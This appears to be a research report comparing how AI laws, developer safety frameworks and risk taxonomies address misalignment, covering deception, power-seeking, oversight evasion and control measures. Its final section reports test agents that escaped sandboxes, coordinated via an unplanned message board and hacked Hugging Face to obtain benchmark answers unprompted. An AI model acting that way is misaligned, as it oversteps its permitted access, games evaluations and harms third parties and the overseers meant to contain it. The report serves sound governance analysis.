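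The EU Code partly makes up for this. It calls for providers to monitor their models after release, make it easy for users to report serious incidents, and consider the tools and software that others may connect to a model. But a provider cannot inspect every shop's agent, and the shop is often the first to see that the agent's report doesn't match the customer's bank account.

### Why these texts reach misalignment

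These laws start from the harm a model could do, whereas security catalogues start from an attacker. Chin prefers "risk modelling" to the security term "threat modelling", as do Samwald and colleagues. A law that covers malfunctions can apply even when there is no attacker. California's legislators wrote that catastrophic risks could come from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", and gave loss of control as an example.

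The laws also bind the companies that train the models. A security team at an ordinary business can restrict an agent's access, but it cannot examine how the model learned its goals. A developer can change the training, test versions without safeguards and decide not to release the model. Duties about a model's tendencies therefore make more sense for developers than for the security teams that typically read OWASP lists.

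The frameworks also differ in the evidence they require. MITRE asks for techniques that someone has at least shown to be feasible, and NIST limited its Generative AI Profile to risks with empirical support. The EU Code invokes the precautionary principle for systemic risks that scientific data cannot yet fully assess, so it can cover severe loss of control before anyone has seen a case. But providers then have to test for a risk that has no agreed test, which makes it easier for them to choose a weak one.

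### Objections from both sides

One objection is that the duties could reach companies whose models pose no such risk. The chairs who drafted the EU chapter share this concern. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they say they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers and warn that the 10^25 threshold could soon cover hundreds of models. They want the Commission to raise the threshold or give companies a quick way to contest their status. Ten detailed commitments are reasonable for a company at the frontier but could be a heavy burden for a small one using last year's methods.

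Critics who find the duties too weak worry mainly about enforcement. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early use of the EU's powers, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". She warned regulators not to neglect loss of control just because no visible "warning shot" had occurred. The AI Office's safety team had only 38 staff in July 2026, though a year earlier the chairs had recommended 100.

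Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* says that policymakers have to act without a shared, usable understanding of "loss of control". The EU Code describes the abilities that people would lose, but SB 53 lists loss of control as a type of incident without defining it. A developer therefore has to decide whether an agent that ignored one instruction to stop counts.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Goryachev's personal blog. OpenAI reportedly argued that public safety should not depend on a company finding such incidents by itself. The incident supports that argument because the models acted during internal testing, where no customer or outside reviewer could have seen them.

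### Could federal law override the states?

The state laws may not last in their present form. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and Congress has considered drafts that would pre-empt it. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed overriding state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's objection that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

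A Senate draft from September would also override state laws, but in exchange it would place a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Congress has passed neither draft. A single national rule would spare developers from meeting a 15-day deadline in one state and a 72-hour deadline in another. The effect on misalignment would depend on whether the federal text kept a duty to report deception, since a power to block unsafe models is of limited use if regulators never hear that a model has deceived its developer.

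### Coverage levels

| Text | Deceptive behaviour | Power-seeking | Goal misgeneralisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duty on systemic risk alone | At least 1 | At least 1 | At least 1 |
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter (July 2025) | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| New York's RAISE Act (as amended in March 2026) | At least 1 | At least 1 | At least 1 |

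The EU Code is the first framework here to reach level 4. It scores 4 on deception because signatories must guard against deception during evaluations and give the AI Office their methods, results and samples. It also scores 4 on power-seeking, but on a narrower basis, because the scoring rules give credit for a control on one form of a behaviour. Signatories must protect against a model copying its own weights elsewhere and describe that protection to the AI Office, but the Code does not require a test for a model that quietly gathers extra permissions.

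SB 53 scores 3 for deceptive behaviour because it specifically requires developers to report it. It doesn't reach 4 because the report needs only a short statement of what happened, and a developer that finds no deception doesn't have to give the state any evidence of how hard it looked. The law names evading control and circumventing oversight, which are forms of power-seeking, but doesn't prescribe any tests or controls for them.

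Goal misgeneralisation again scores lowest. The EU Code's phrase "misalignment with human intent" could include it, and the Code's open-ended tests might reveal it. To score higher, the Code would need to require providers to test whether a model still pursues the intended goal in conditions that differ from its training.

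## What do AI developers' own safety frameworks commit them to?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all address misalignment in their safety frameworks, but their commitments on it are looser than those on misuse. Only Anthropic has a threshold specifically for misaligned systems. Google DeepMind tracks abilities that a deceptive model would need, and OpenAI lists most misalignment risks for further study. California law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

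### From a dangerous capability to a safeguard

These frameworks share a basic design. The developer defines a dangerous capability, sets a threshold for it, tests whether a model has reached the threshold, and adds safeguards if it has.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applies this design to weapons. A model reaches one threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Testers can measure how well the model handles the difficult steps. For such models, Anthropic promises filters that block dangerous requests, exemptions only for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and security controls.

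### Why the design suits misuse better

Testers can measure a capability fairly directly by asking the model to do the task, giving it every reasonable help, and seeing whether it succeeds. But measuring how well a model can lie doesn't show how often it will. Testers can only infer a tendency to deceive, because they see the model's behaviour in a limited number of situations and have to judge how it will behave in all the others.

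A safeguard against misalignment also has to work even if the model itself tries to undermine it, which gets harder to ensure as models do more of a company's work. Anthropic warns that AI systems might eventually do much of the research behind risk assessments, so assessors would have to consider whether those systems had manipulated the evidence.

Developers partly avoid the problem by testing for abilities that a misaligned model would need. If a model cannot evade its monitors, it is unlikely to do lasting harm in secret, whatever its goals. For this reason, Anthropic expects early safety arguments to "rely heavily on capability limitations". But the argument weakens as models improve, and developers eventually need evidence about how a model tends to behave.

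### OpenAI: thresholds for capabilities, research on misalignment

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds in three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and the "Critical" level if it could open new ones. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before releasing a High model and while developing a Critical one.

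OpenAI lists the behaviours closest to misalignment separately, as "Research Categories". They include sandbagging, undermining safeguards, and autonomous replication and adaptation, in which a model copies itself, gathers resources and resists shutdown. OpenAI studies these risks but has not defined High or Critical levels for them, so no test result automatically triggers a safeguard. Among other conditions, OpenAI tracks a category only if evaluators can measure the risk, which is difficult for a tendency to deceive.

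The cybersecurity threshold can still help against misalignment. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached the Critical level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This ability is dangerous whether a criminal directs the model or the model uses it unprompted, as in the July attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI's safeguards for Astra cover alignment and monitoring as well as cyber abuse. But a model that often lied would not reach the threshold if it was poor at hacking.

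*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from AI Lab Watch, welcomed the 2025 version's attention to misaligned models inside the company, since the 2023 version had only one sentence on alignment. It still called the framework "totally inadequate, especially for misalignment risks", partly because OpenAI did not say how certain it must be that its safeguards work.

OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, Constantin reported in August (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company has already announced more secure research environments and wider monitoring of models' written reasoning. The new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20 per cent, according to Constantin. In September, OpenAI also began publishing reports of misaligned behaviour.

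OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for the biggest potential change, which is to require developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a rule would cover cases like the ROME agent's, which arose during training. OpenAI was still drafting the rules in late September.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, gives misalignment a more prominent place than the company's Preparedness Framework does. It has risk tiers for the same four risks as the EU Code, including loss of control, which is not a tracked category in the Preparedness Framework. However, OpenAI (2026) describes the *Frontier Governance Framework* as an explanation of how the company's practices fit legal requirements, and says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation.

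### Google DeepMind: a tracked level for stealth

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is built around "Critical Capability Levels". Version 3.1, from April 2026, sets them for three kinds of misuse: weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A separate section combines misalignment with machine learning research and development. Combining them makes sense because a model that carries out AI research has unusual opportunities to influence its successors.

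In that section, research and development has Critical Capability Levels, while misalignment has a "Tracked Capability Level" for stealth and situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to get around oversight, and situational awareness is the ability to work out and use facts about the setting the model is running in. A model would probably need both to deceive its overseers for long, so the threshold concerns a model's ability to deceive rather than its inclination to do so.

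Google DeepMind (2025) reserves critical levels for the threats that need the most rigorous governance and mitigation, so stealth is not among them. The company can reply that it also applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. Tracking an ability early is also useful, because a developer that waited for proof of serious deception might learn of it too late.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in the Frontier Risk newsletter, considers the update an improvement, mainly because of the tracked levels and stronger security. It criticises the thin section on governance and the continued reliance on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders. That reliance matters more for misalignment than for misuse, because a developer has more room for optimism when judging a model's tendencies than when scoring it on a set of biology tasks.

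### Anthropic: a threshold for misaligned systems

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in July 2026, has a threshold called "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". It covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for independent action and "subterfuge". A system meets the threshold if it could plausibly carry out sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe.

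This threshold depends on how a model is used as well as what it can do. A model could cross it without further training if the company gave it more access or relied on it more. Anthropic expects the risk to arise first inside AI companies, where models could manipulate their successors' training or the evidence about their own safety.

Anthropic says a developer "should make a strong argument" that its systems will not carry out such sabotage. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, it expects the argument to draw on restricted access, code review, monitoring, tests of whether a model could commit sabotage unnoticed, and evidence that the model is not prone to deceive. Anthropic names no single test for the threshold and says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed one.

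Anthropic's recommendation on misaligned systems is for the whole industry, and the company says it cannot commit to following it unilaterally. It expects to keep meeting the recommendation but does not guarantee that it will. It plans to describe its models' capabilities and propensities, its monitoring and the overall risk in a Risk Report every three to six months.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, shows what the argument looks like in practice. It includes the following claims:

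- The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
- The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is low.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
- The expected harm from severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low.
- Monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned in one of these ways, though Anthropic is less sure of this for misalignment that is both general and undetected.

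Anthropic supports the third claim with its experience of earlier models, an examination of how it trained the current ones, and an alignment assessment. No one of these would be enough alone. The evidence from training is useful because it doesn't depend on how the finished model behaves in a test. Anthropic also says the whole case could fail if models have stronger covert abilities than it believes, recognise evaluations more often than it believes, or change suddenly as they grow.

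### A threshold that Anthropic says it has met

Anthropic's most demanding measures against misalignment are tied to a different threshold, automated research and development. A developer reaches it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles, AI is plausibly responsible for much of that increase, and further acceleration is likely.

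Anthropic defines doubling the pace of progress as making two years' progress in one. Suppose a developer normally uses 3 times as much computing power each year and makes its algorithms 3 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain in one year. Doubling the researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the pace.

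Even this threshold has proved hard to apply. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

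On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner notes that the company based this decision on what it expects from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold.

For this threshold, Anthropic plans several measures that bear on misalignment. It promises to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for concerning behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. It also promises to assess its models' tendencies systematically, partly by studying their internal workings, and to get external review of the reports on this work. But the policy does not require Anthropic to stop training when it crosses the threshold. According to Zinner, the company is still "evaluating the implications".

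### How the early thresholds changed

All three developers once had a threshold for something close to power-seeking. Each has since removed it or made it less important.

| Developer | Early threshold | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Autonomous replication and adaptation (2023) | Became a "checkpoint" for further testing in October 2024, and is not among the thresholds in version 3.4 |
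| OpenAI | Model autonomy (2023) | Gave way in April 2025 to a category for self-improvement, while self-replication moved to the research list |
| Google DeepMind | Autonomy, including acquiring resources to run copies of itself (2024) | Is not among the capability levels in version 3.1 |

Anthropic said its original threshold for a model's ability to gather resources or copy itself was too low to justify its stronger safeguards. That is a reasonable ground for changing the threshold, but none of the three developers now has a threshold specifically for these abilities.

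Developers paid more attention to deception over the same period. Google DeepMind (2025) added a section on "deceptive alignment" to the second version of its framework in February 2025, and proposed automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning as an initial safeguard. Version 3.1 replaced that section with the joint section. OpenAI added its research categories in April 2025.

Anthropic's policy came to cover more risks, but its commitments weakened. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic still required an "affirmative case" for any model above a certain research threshold, which had to identify the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced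 them (Anthropic, 2026). It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but admitted that crossing it was getting harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy moved the strongest requirements into its recommendations for industry.

Some developers' first frameworks covered only misuse. Meta's, from February 2025, set thresholds for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological risks, so a model that falsified reports to its overseers would not have crossed any of them.

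### What happens when a rival doesn't stop?

Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It has retained some conditional commitments. For example, if it develops a model that meets the automated research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025).

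The competitive argument is plausible, but every company can make it. Leading developers are often only months apart, so Anthropic may rarely have clear evidence that it is safely ahead, and a promise that depends on such evidence may seldom take effect.

Developers sometimes delay without being forced to. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November 2026 that the company had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this a proactive step and not a response to an incident. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei also described pausing the release of new models until the filters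 against misuse improved, and limiting employees' use of one model while Anthropic strengthened its monitoring.

These delays were costly, and two of them directly concerned misalignment. But Anthropic decided on the higher standard for pretraining shortly before applying it. The published policy sets no fixed alignment standard that a model must meet before training, so future management could choose differently without breaking the policy.

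### The Oxford report and MIRI's objection

In the University of Oxford report *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) argue that frontier AI safety practices often fit poorly with established risk management and may even undermine it. They sort the open problems into three types: a lack of scientific consensus, conflict with established frameworks, and failure to apply what experts already agree on. They deliberately propose no solutions.

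Established risk management sets the criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before anyone analyses the risk. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of a safety goal that no single failure shall cause loss of life. Anthropic instead asks for a "strong argument", which leaves open how much risk is too much. It also revised its automated research threshold in April and July 2026, months before announcing that it had met the threshold. The July revision specified that a steady or slowing pace of progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might continue without accelerating. The new definition may well be better, but a company cannot expect outsiders to rely much on a limit that it revises when close to reaching it.

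Anthropic responds that detailed rules written in advance had proved too rigid, because the best tests and safeguards keep changing. The company's experience with its earlier policy partly supports this. In 2024, it found that testing every three months had pushed its teams to favor frequent evaluations over thorough ones.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, argued in 2025 that such frameworks imply too much confidence. They work only if developers have anticipated the right dangers, their tests reveal a dangerous model in time, and suitable safeguards exist by then. All three assumptions are least secure for misalignment. Nobody knows how to prove that a very capable model has the right goals, so a plan to add the necessary safeguard when a model reaches the threshold may depend on one that nobody has invented.

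OpenAI concedes part of this when it calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power is difficult. Anthropic makes a similar concession by listing ways its own argument could fail. But neither company concludes that it should stop developing AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that developers can make the risks very small with the right choices, that a halt is infeasible, and that it would be wrong to let authoritarian states build advanced AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely.

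The disagreement is partly about who has to prove what. Under a threshold-based policy, a developer can usually continue until it finds evidence of danger. MIRI's objection is strongest here, because failing to find deception is weak evidence that there is none. Anthropic's newer approach, which requires the developer to argue that its systems are safe, answers the objection better in principle. In practice, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the argument is good enough. The annual outside review covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether it reached the right conclusion. A full external review of a Risk Report is required only if the report both covers a model above the automated research threshold and has significant redactions, or if the trust that oversees the company requests one.

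### Coverage levels

| Framework | Deceptive behaviour | Power-seeking | Goal misgeneralisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | At least 2 | At least 2 | At least 1 |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | At least 1 | At least 1 | At least 1 |
| Google DeepMind's framework 3.1 (April 2026) | At least 3 | At least 1 | At least 1 |
| Anthropic's policy 3.4 (July 2026) | 3 | 2 | 2 |

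OpenAI scores 2 for the first two behaviours because it includes them in its research categories but sets no threshold for them. Google DeepMind scores 3 for deceptive behaviour because it has a capability level for stealth, although a model could reach that level without deceiving anyone.

Anthropic scores 3 for deceptive behaviour because it recommends that the industry provide specific evidence that a model lacks the propensity to deceive. Outsiders can already read the Risk Reports, so Anthropic would score 4 if it committed to providing that evidence itself. Its score of 2 for power-seeking is based on the danger that a model will manipulate its successors' training, which is a way of escaping correction.

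Anthropic scores 2 for goal misgeneralisation, the highest score so far for that behaviour. At the automated research threshold, it wants developers to show that their models "have not been deliberately or inadvertently trained with dangerous goals". Inadvertently training a model to pursue the wrong goal is close to what happened in CoinRun, although a wrong goal isn't necessarily dangerous. To score 3, Anthropic would need to specify a test that distinguishes the intended goal from a likely substitute.

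## What do counts across many frameworks show?

Researchers who have compared dozens of AI risk frameworks find that about half mention misalignment and more mention misuse. Very few of the measures the frameworks propose concern the alignment of the model itself. These counts help show whether the frameworks examined so far are typical, but most of the counts cover what a document mentions, not what it requires.

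### How the MIT repository works

The largest count comes from MIT's database, *The AI risk repository*. A search for documents that classify AI risks yielded 43 from about 17,000 records, and experts have since suggested another 31 that qualified. The latest edition, from March 2026, contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

The team records each risk as its source presents it, then classifies it by cause and by subject. To classify the cause, the team notes whether a person or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after release. For example, a criminal's use of a chatbot for fraud would be human, intentional and after release. "Intentional" means only that the outcome is an expected result of pursuing a goal, so the label can apply to an AI system without any claim about its mind.

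There are 24 subjects, grouped into seven broad domains. Misalignment appears as "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values".

Most frameworks cover fewer than half of the subjects in MIT's AI Risk Repository. In the April 2025 edition, the median framework covered 8 of the 24 subjects, and the broadest, by Gipiškis and colleagues, covered 19. MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL) reported in 2024 that even the most thorough framework missed about 30 per cent of the risks found across all the frameworks.

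### About half of the frameworks mention misalignment

The April 2025 edition sorts 1,612 risks from 65 frameworks by subject. Two frameworks contained no risks the team could classify, so the shares of frameworks are out of 63. The last column counts only the frameworks from the first release, in August 2024, using the 2025 classifications.

| Subject | Share of risks | Share of frameworks | Share of first-release frameworks |
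|---|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones | 7% | 48% | 46% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 4% | 25% | 20% |
| Malicious use, all kinds | 16% | 71% | 68% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (part of malicious use) | 5% | 57% | 54% |
| Security weaknesses in AI systems, and attacks on them | 7% | 37% | 32% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 9% | 56% | 59% |

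The share of frameworks that mention misalignment has hardly changed since 2024. The shares that mention dangerous capabilities and attacks on AI systems each rose by about 5 percentage points, while the share that mentions lack of capability or robustness, the subject closest to ordinary mistakes, fell by about 3.

The nine frameworks added in December 2025 could have changed these figures only slightly. The share of frameworks that mention misalignment would be 42 per cent if none of the nine did and 54 per cent if all did. Four of them deal with loss of control or some form of alignment, judging by the descriptions in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). If only those four counted as mentioning misalignment, the share would be 47 per cent.

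### Misuse without misalignment

The repository also marks which subjects each framework mentions, which makes it possible to compare misuse and misalignment directly.

| | Mentions misalignment | Does not mention misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions malicious use | 23 frameworks | 22 frameworks |
| Does not mention malicious use | 7 frameworks | 11 frameworks |

About a third of the frameworks mention misuse but not misalignment, and only a ninth do the reverse. NIST's Generative AI Profile, which lost its references to misalignment before publication, is in the first group.

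More frameworks in the repository mention misalignment than attacks on AI systems, even though many security catalogues leave misalignment out. This is probably because of how the team chose its sources. It excluded documents about a single category of risk, which would rule out a catalogue of attacks such as MITRE ATLAS. The counts are therefore weak evidence of what security teams read. The repository's 74 documents are 25 peer-reviewed articles, 26 preprints, 8 conference papers and 15 reports, and organisations are not required to follow journal articles.

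### What counts as a mention

A framework counts as mentioning misalignment if it has just one entry on it. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines the category to include reward hacking, goal misgeneralisation, and the use of deception or other dangerous capabilities to seek power. A framework that discusses only reward hacking therefore counts as much as one that covers all of these. The 48 per cent figure does not show how many frameworks cover deceptive behaviour, how many cover power-seeking, or how many cover goal misgeneralisation.

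Some entries counted as misalignment are partly about something else. PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces entries from the repository, has one headed "Safety" that includes a warning about misuse by malicious individuals or groups, especially with open-source models. Another entry on the site, in the same category, describes AI that tries to seize control from people, similar to the warning in China's framework. The second entry is much closer to power-seeking, but each adds one to the total.

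Counts by the seven broad domains lose even more detail. The repository marks NIST's Generative AI Profile as covering all seven, including "AI system safety, failures & limitations", which contains misalignment. But the only subject marked for NIST within that domain is lack of transparency or interpretability. Someone who saw only the domain summary could easily conclude that NIST had covered misalignment.

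The information on causes allows a stricter count. The team attributed 72 per cent of the misalignment entries to an AI system, 9 per cent to people, and the rest to neither alone or to an unclear cause. Misalignment falls from 7 per cent of all risks to about 5 per cent if only entries attributed to an AI system are counted, and malicious use falls from 16 per cent to about 12 per cent if only those attributed to people are counted. Malicious use still has more than twice as many entries, so loose classification doesn't explain the gap.

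### Laws and policies in the AGORA archive

Another project by the same group covers documents closer to law. AGORA is an archive of AI laws, regulations, standards and similar texts, kept by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes a pilot in which researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used it to classify more than 950 documents with the MIT categories. As of March 2026, the current version, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, classifies more than 1,000.

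| Subjects covered by the most documents | Subjects covered by the fewest documents |
|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems, and attacks on them | AI welfare and rights |
| Governance failure | Risks from interactions between AI systems |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort |
| Compromise of privacy | Concentration of power |
| Lack of transparency | Environmental harm |

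Neither misalignment nor dangerous capabilities is among the five most or five least covered subjects, so each ranks between sixth and nineteenth out of 24. Attacks on AI systems are in the top five, although they appear in fewer of the repository's frameworks than misalignment does. Lawmakers may have found security easier to write about. The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that coverage may reflect how mature a topic is in policy debate, whether legal or technical frameworks already exist for it, and how directly it matches established regulatory concepts. Security and privacy do well on all three, while a regulator writing a rule on goal misgeneralisation has few existing examples to work from.

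The contrast is only suggestive, because the two projects used different methods. Michaels, Saeri and Slattery (2026) caution in *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* that limitations in the group's datasets restrict direct comparison. Most of the AGORA documents come from the United States, and many are proposals, so a bill that never passed counts as much as a law in force.

The classifications also contain errors. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warned on an earlier version of the map that the model had not classified "governance failure" reliably enough for the category's high ranking to be usable. The group has since found that the model tends to overstate the coverage of documents that use the language of governance. This could inflate the counts for misalignment too. A bill that calls for "human oversight" might be credited with covering systems that escape oversight, even if its drafters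 were thinking of a clerk who checks a chatbot's letters. A systematic validation study is still under way.

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), which compares a separate set of frameworks, finds a similar pattern. Its category for security and misuse has close matches in ten or more frameworks, as do its categories for bias and privacy. Only frameworks written for agents cover agentic AI strongly. The agentic AI category includes technical risks from agents in general, so a framework can match it without addressing misalignment.

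### One per cent of the measures

A framework can mention misalignment without proposing any way to address it. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) extracted 831 measures for reducing AI risk from 13 widely discussed documents and sorted nearly all of them into 23 types.

| Type of measure | Number | Share | Documents that include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and auditing | 127 | 15% | 12 of 13 |
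| Risk management | 125 | 15% | 13 of 13 |
| Monitoring after release | 50 | 6% | 9 of 13 |
| Security of models and infrastructure | 32 | 4% | 11 of 13 |
| Control of who can use a system | 23 | 3% | 7 of 13 |
| Model alignment | 9 | 1% | 5 of 13 |

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), an earlier report on the same survey, highlights the low figure for alignment and calls alignment measures fundamentally important against catastrophic risks. Saeri and colleagues add that a rarely mentioned measure is not necessarily unimportant or rarely used.

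The 1 per cent figure understates what the documents offer against misalignment, because it covers only technical methods for making a system understand and follow human values and intentions, such as changes to its training. A test for deception would probably count as testing, and a monitor that compared an agent's reports with its logs as monitoring, though both address misalignment without changing the model. One document in the survey proposes an "AI alignment validation system", which could reasonably count as either alignment or testing.

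The total also depends heavily on two long documents. NIST's Generative AI Profile supplied 203 of the 831 measures and a UK government paper supplied 170, together 45 per cent. Excluding both would raise the share of alignment measures to at most 2 per cent, or 9 out of 458, which assumes that all nine came from the other documents.

However, a framework's length is a poor guide to its strength. The third draft of the EU Code of Practice contributed only 16 measures to the total, so NIST's profile has almost 13 times as much weight. Yet the final Code reaches coverage level 4 for deceptive behaviour and power-seeking, while the profile reaches level 1 for both. The survey also includes California's SB 1047, which never became law.

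The survey also gives reason for caution about the AGORA project. Saeri and colleagues had planned to rely on language models to extract measures, but the models sometimes missed measures, merged them or made them up, so people checked every extraction and classification. For AGORA, which has more than 1,000 documents, the group relies on spot checks instead.

### Scoring what frameworks require

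Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, tried to avoid the weakness of counting mentions. He scored 21 laws, declarations, voluntary frameworks and company policies on 29 risks. A document received 0 if it did not mention a risk, 1 if it referred to it, 2 if it included some provisions to reduce it, and 3 if it also had a means of enforcement. He scored what documents mandate rather than what they imply, so an aspiration in a preamble could receive 1 at most.

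The average was 0.64, and only 2 per cent of the 609 scores were 3s. Alignment and control scored highest of the eight groups of risks, at 1.04. But that score means barely more than a reference, and the group average hides large differences between risks, so it is weak evidence against the idea that frameworks neglect misalignment. Monitoring for deceptive alignment, in which a system only appears to share its overseers' aims, was one of 11 risks with almost no coverage in any of the documents.

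Averages can also make it hard to see that one document covers a risk well. If one document scored 3 on a risk and the other 20 scored 0, the average would be 3 ÷ 21, or 0.14, which would suggest that the risk was neglected. But if that one document bound every leading developer, it could matter more than the other 20 together. Another weakness is that one person set the scores, although he published them with his reasons and the passages he relied on.

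Franklin scored Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies 2.3 on alignment and control, and the EU AI Act 1.3. He argues that companies write most about risks they already have tools to handle. He gave companies credit for having provisions, even voluntary ones, and notes that no company policy scored 3 on anything.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) is much less favourable to the companies. It scores their frameworks on how they govern, identify, analyse and treat risks, and the median score is 18 per cent. It describes their measures against loss of control as "vastly underdeveloped". The two results are compatible, because a company policy can be stronger than most laws on misalignment and still fall far short of good risk management. On the treatment of risks, the median company scores 21 per cent. A company that adopted the best practices found across the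 industry would score 54 per cent, a large improvement that would still leave much undone.

The number of frameworks that qualify falls quickly as the standard rises. Of the 22 frameworks scored so far, 10 (45 per cent) name at least one of the three behaviours. This is close to the repository's 48 per cent, although the 22 are not a random sample and some of their scores are minimums. Six have a specific test or control for at least one behaviour, and only the EU Code requires checkable evidence. Only one framework names goal misgeneralisation, and none has a specific test for it or requires evidence.

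## How would each framework classify a real incident that had no attacker?

Counting the frameworks that mention misalignment doesn't show whether they could be used to classify a real case. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a useful test because OpenAI's agents carried it out and nobody had told them to. Most security frameworks can describe the break-in, but few have a way to record that no person directed it. California law did not require a report of the incident, and the EU's reporting rules may not apply to it.

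### What the agents did

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to obtain a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to stay in sandboxes cut off from the internet, and OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI says in its technical report that two models took part in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that did most of it.

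The trouble began in training two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note on an internal server asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became an unplanned message board. By late May, some agents had also reached the internet, and a team at OpenAI had noticed both problems. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. Heavy use by the agents crashed the server on 4 July. OpenAI cleared the message board while repairing the server and resumed the tests on 7 July.

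The agents were back on the internet the next day. They reasoned that Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers, might have the answers to their tasks. From 10 July, they broke in using login credentials they had found exposed online and flaws in the company's systems. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. Hugging Face's account, reported by Fortune (2026), says they took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed.

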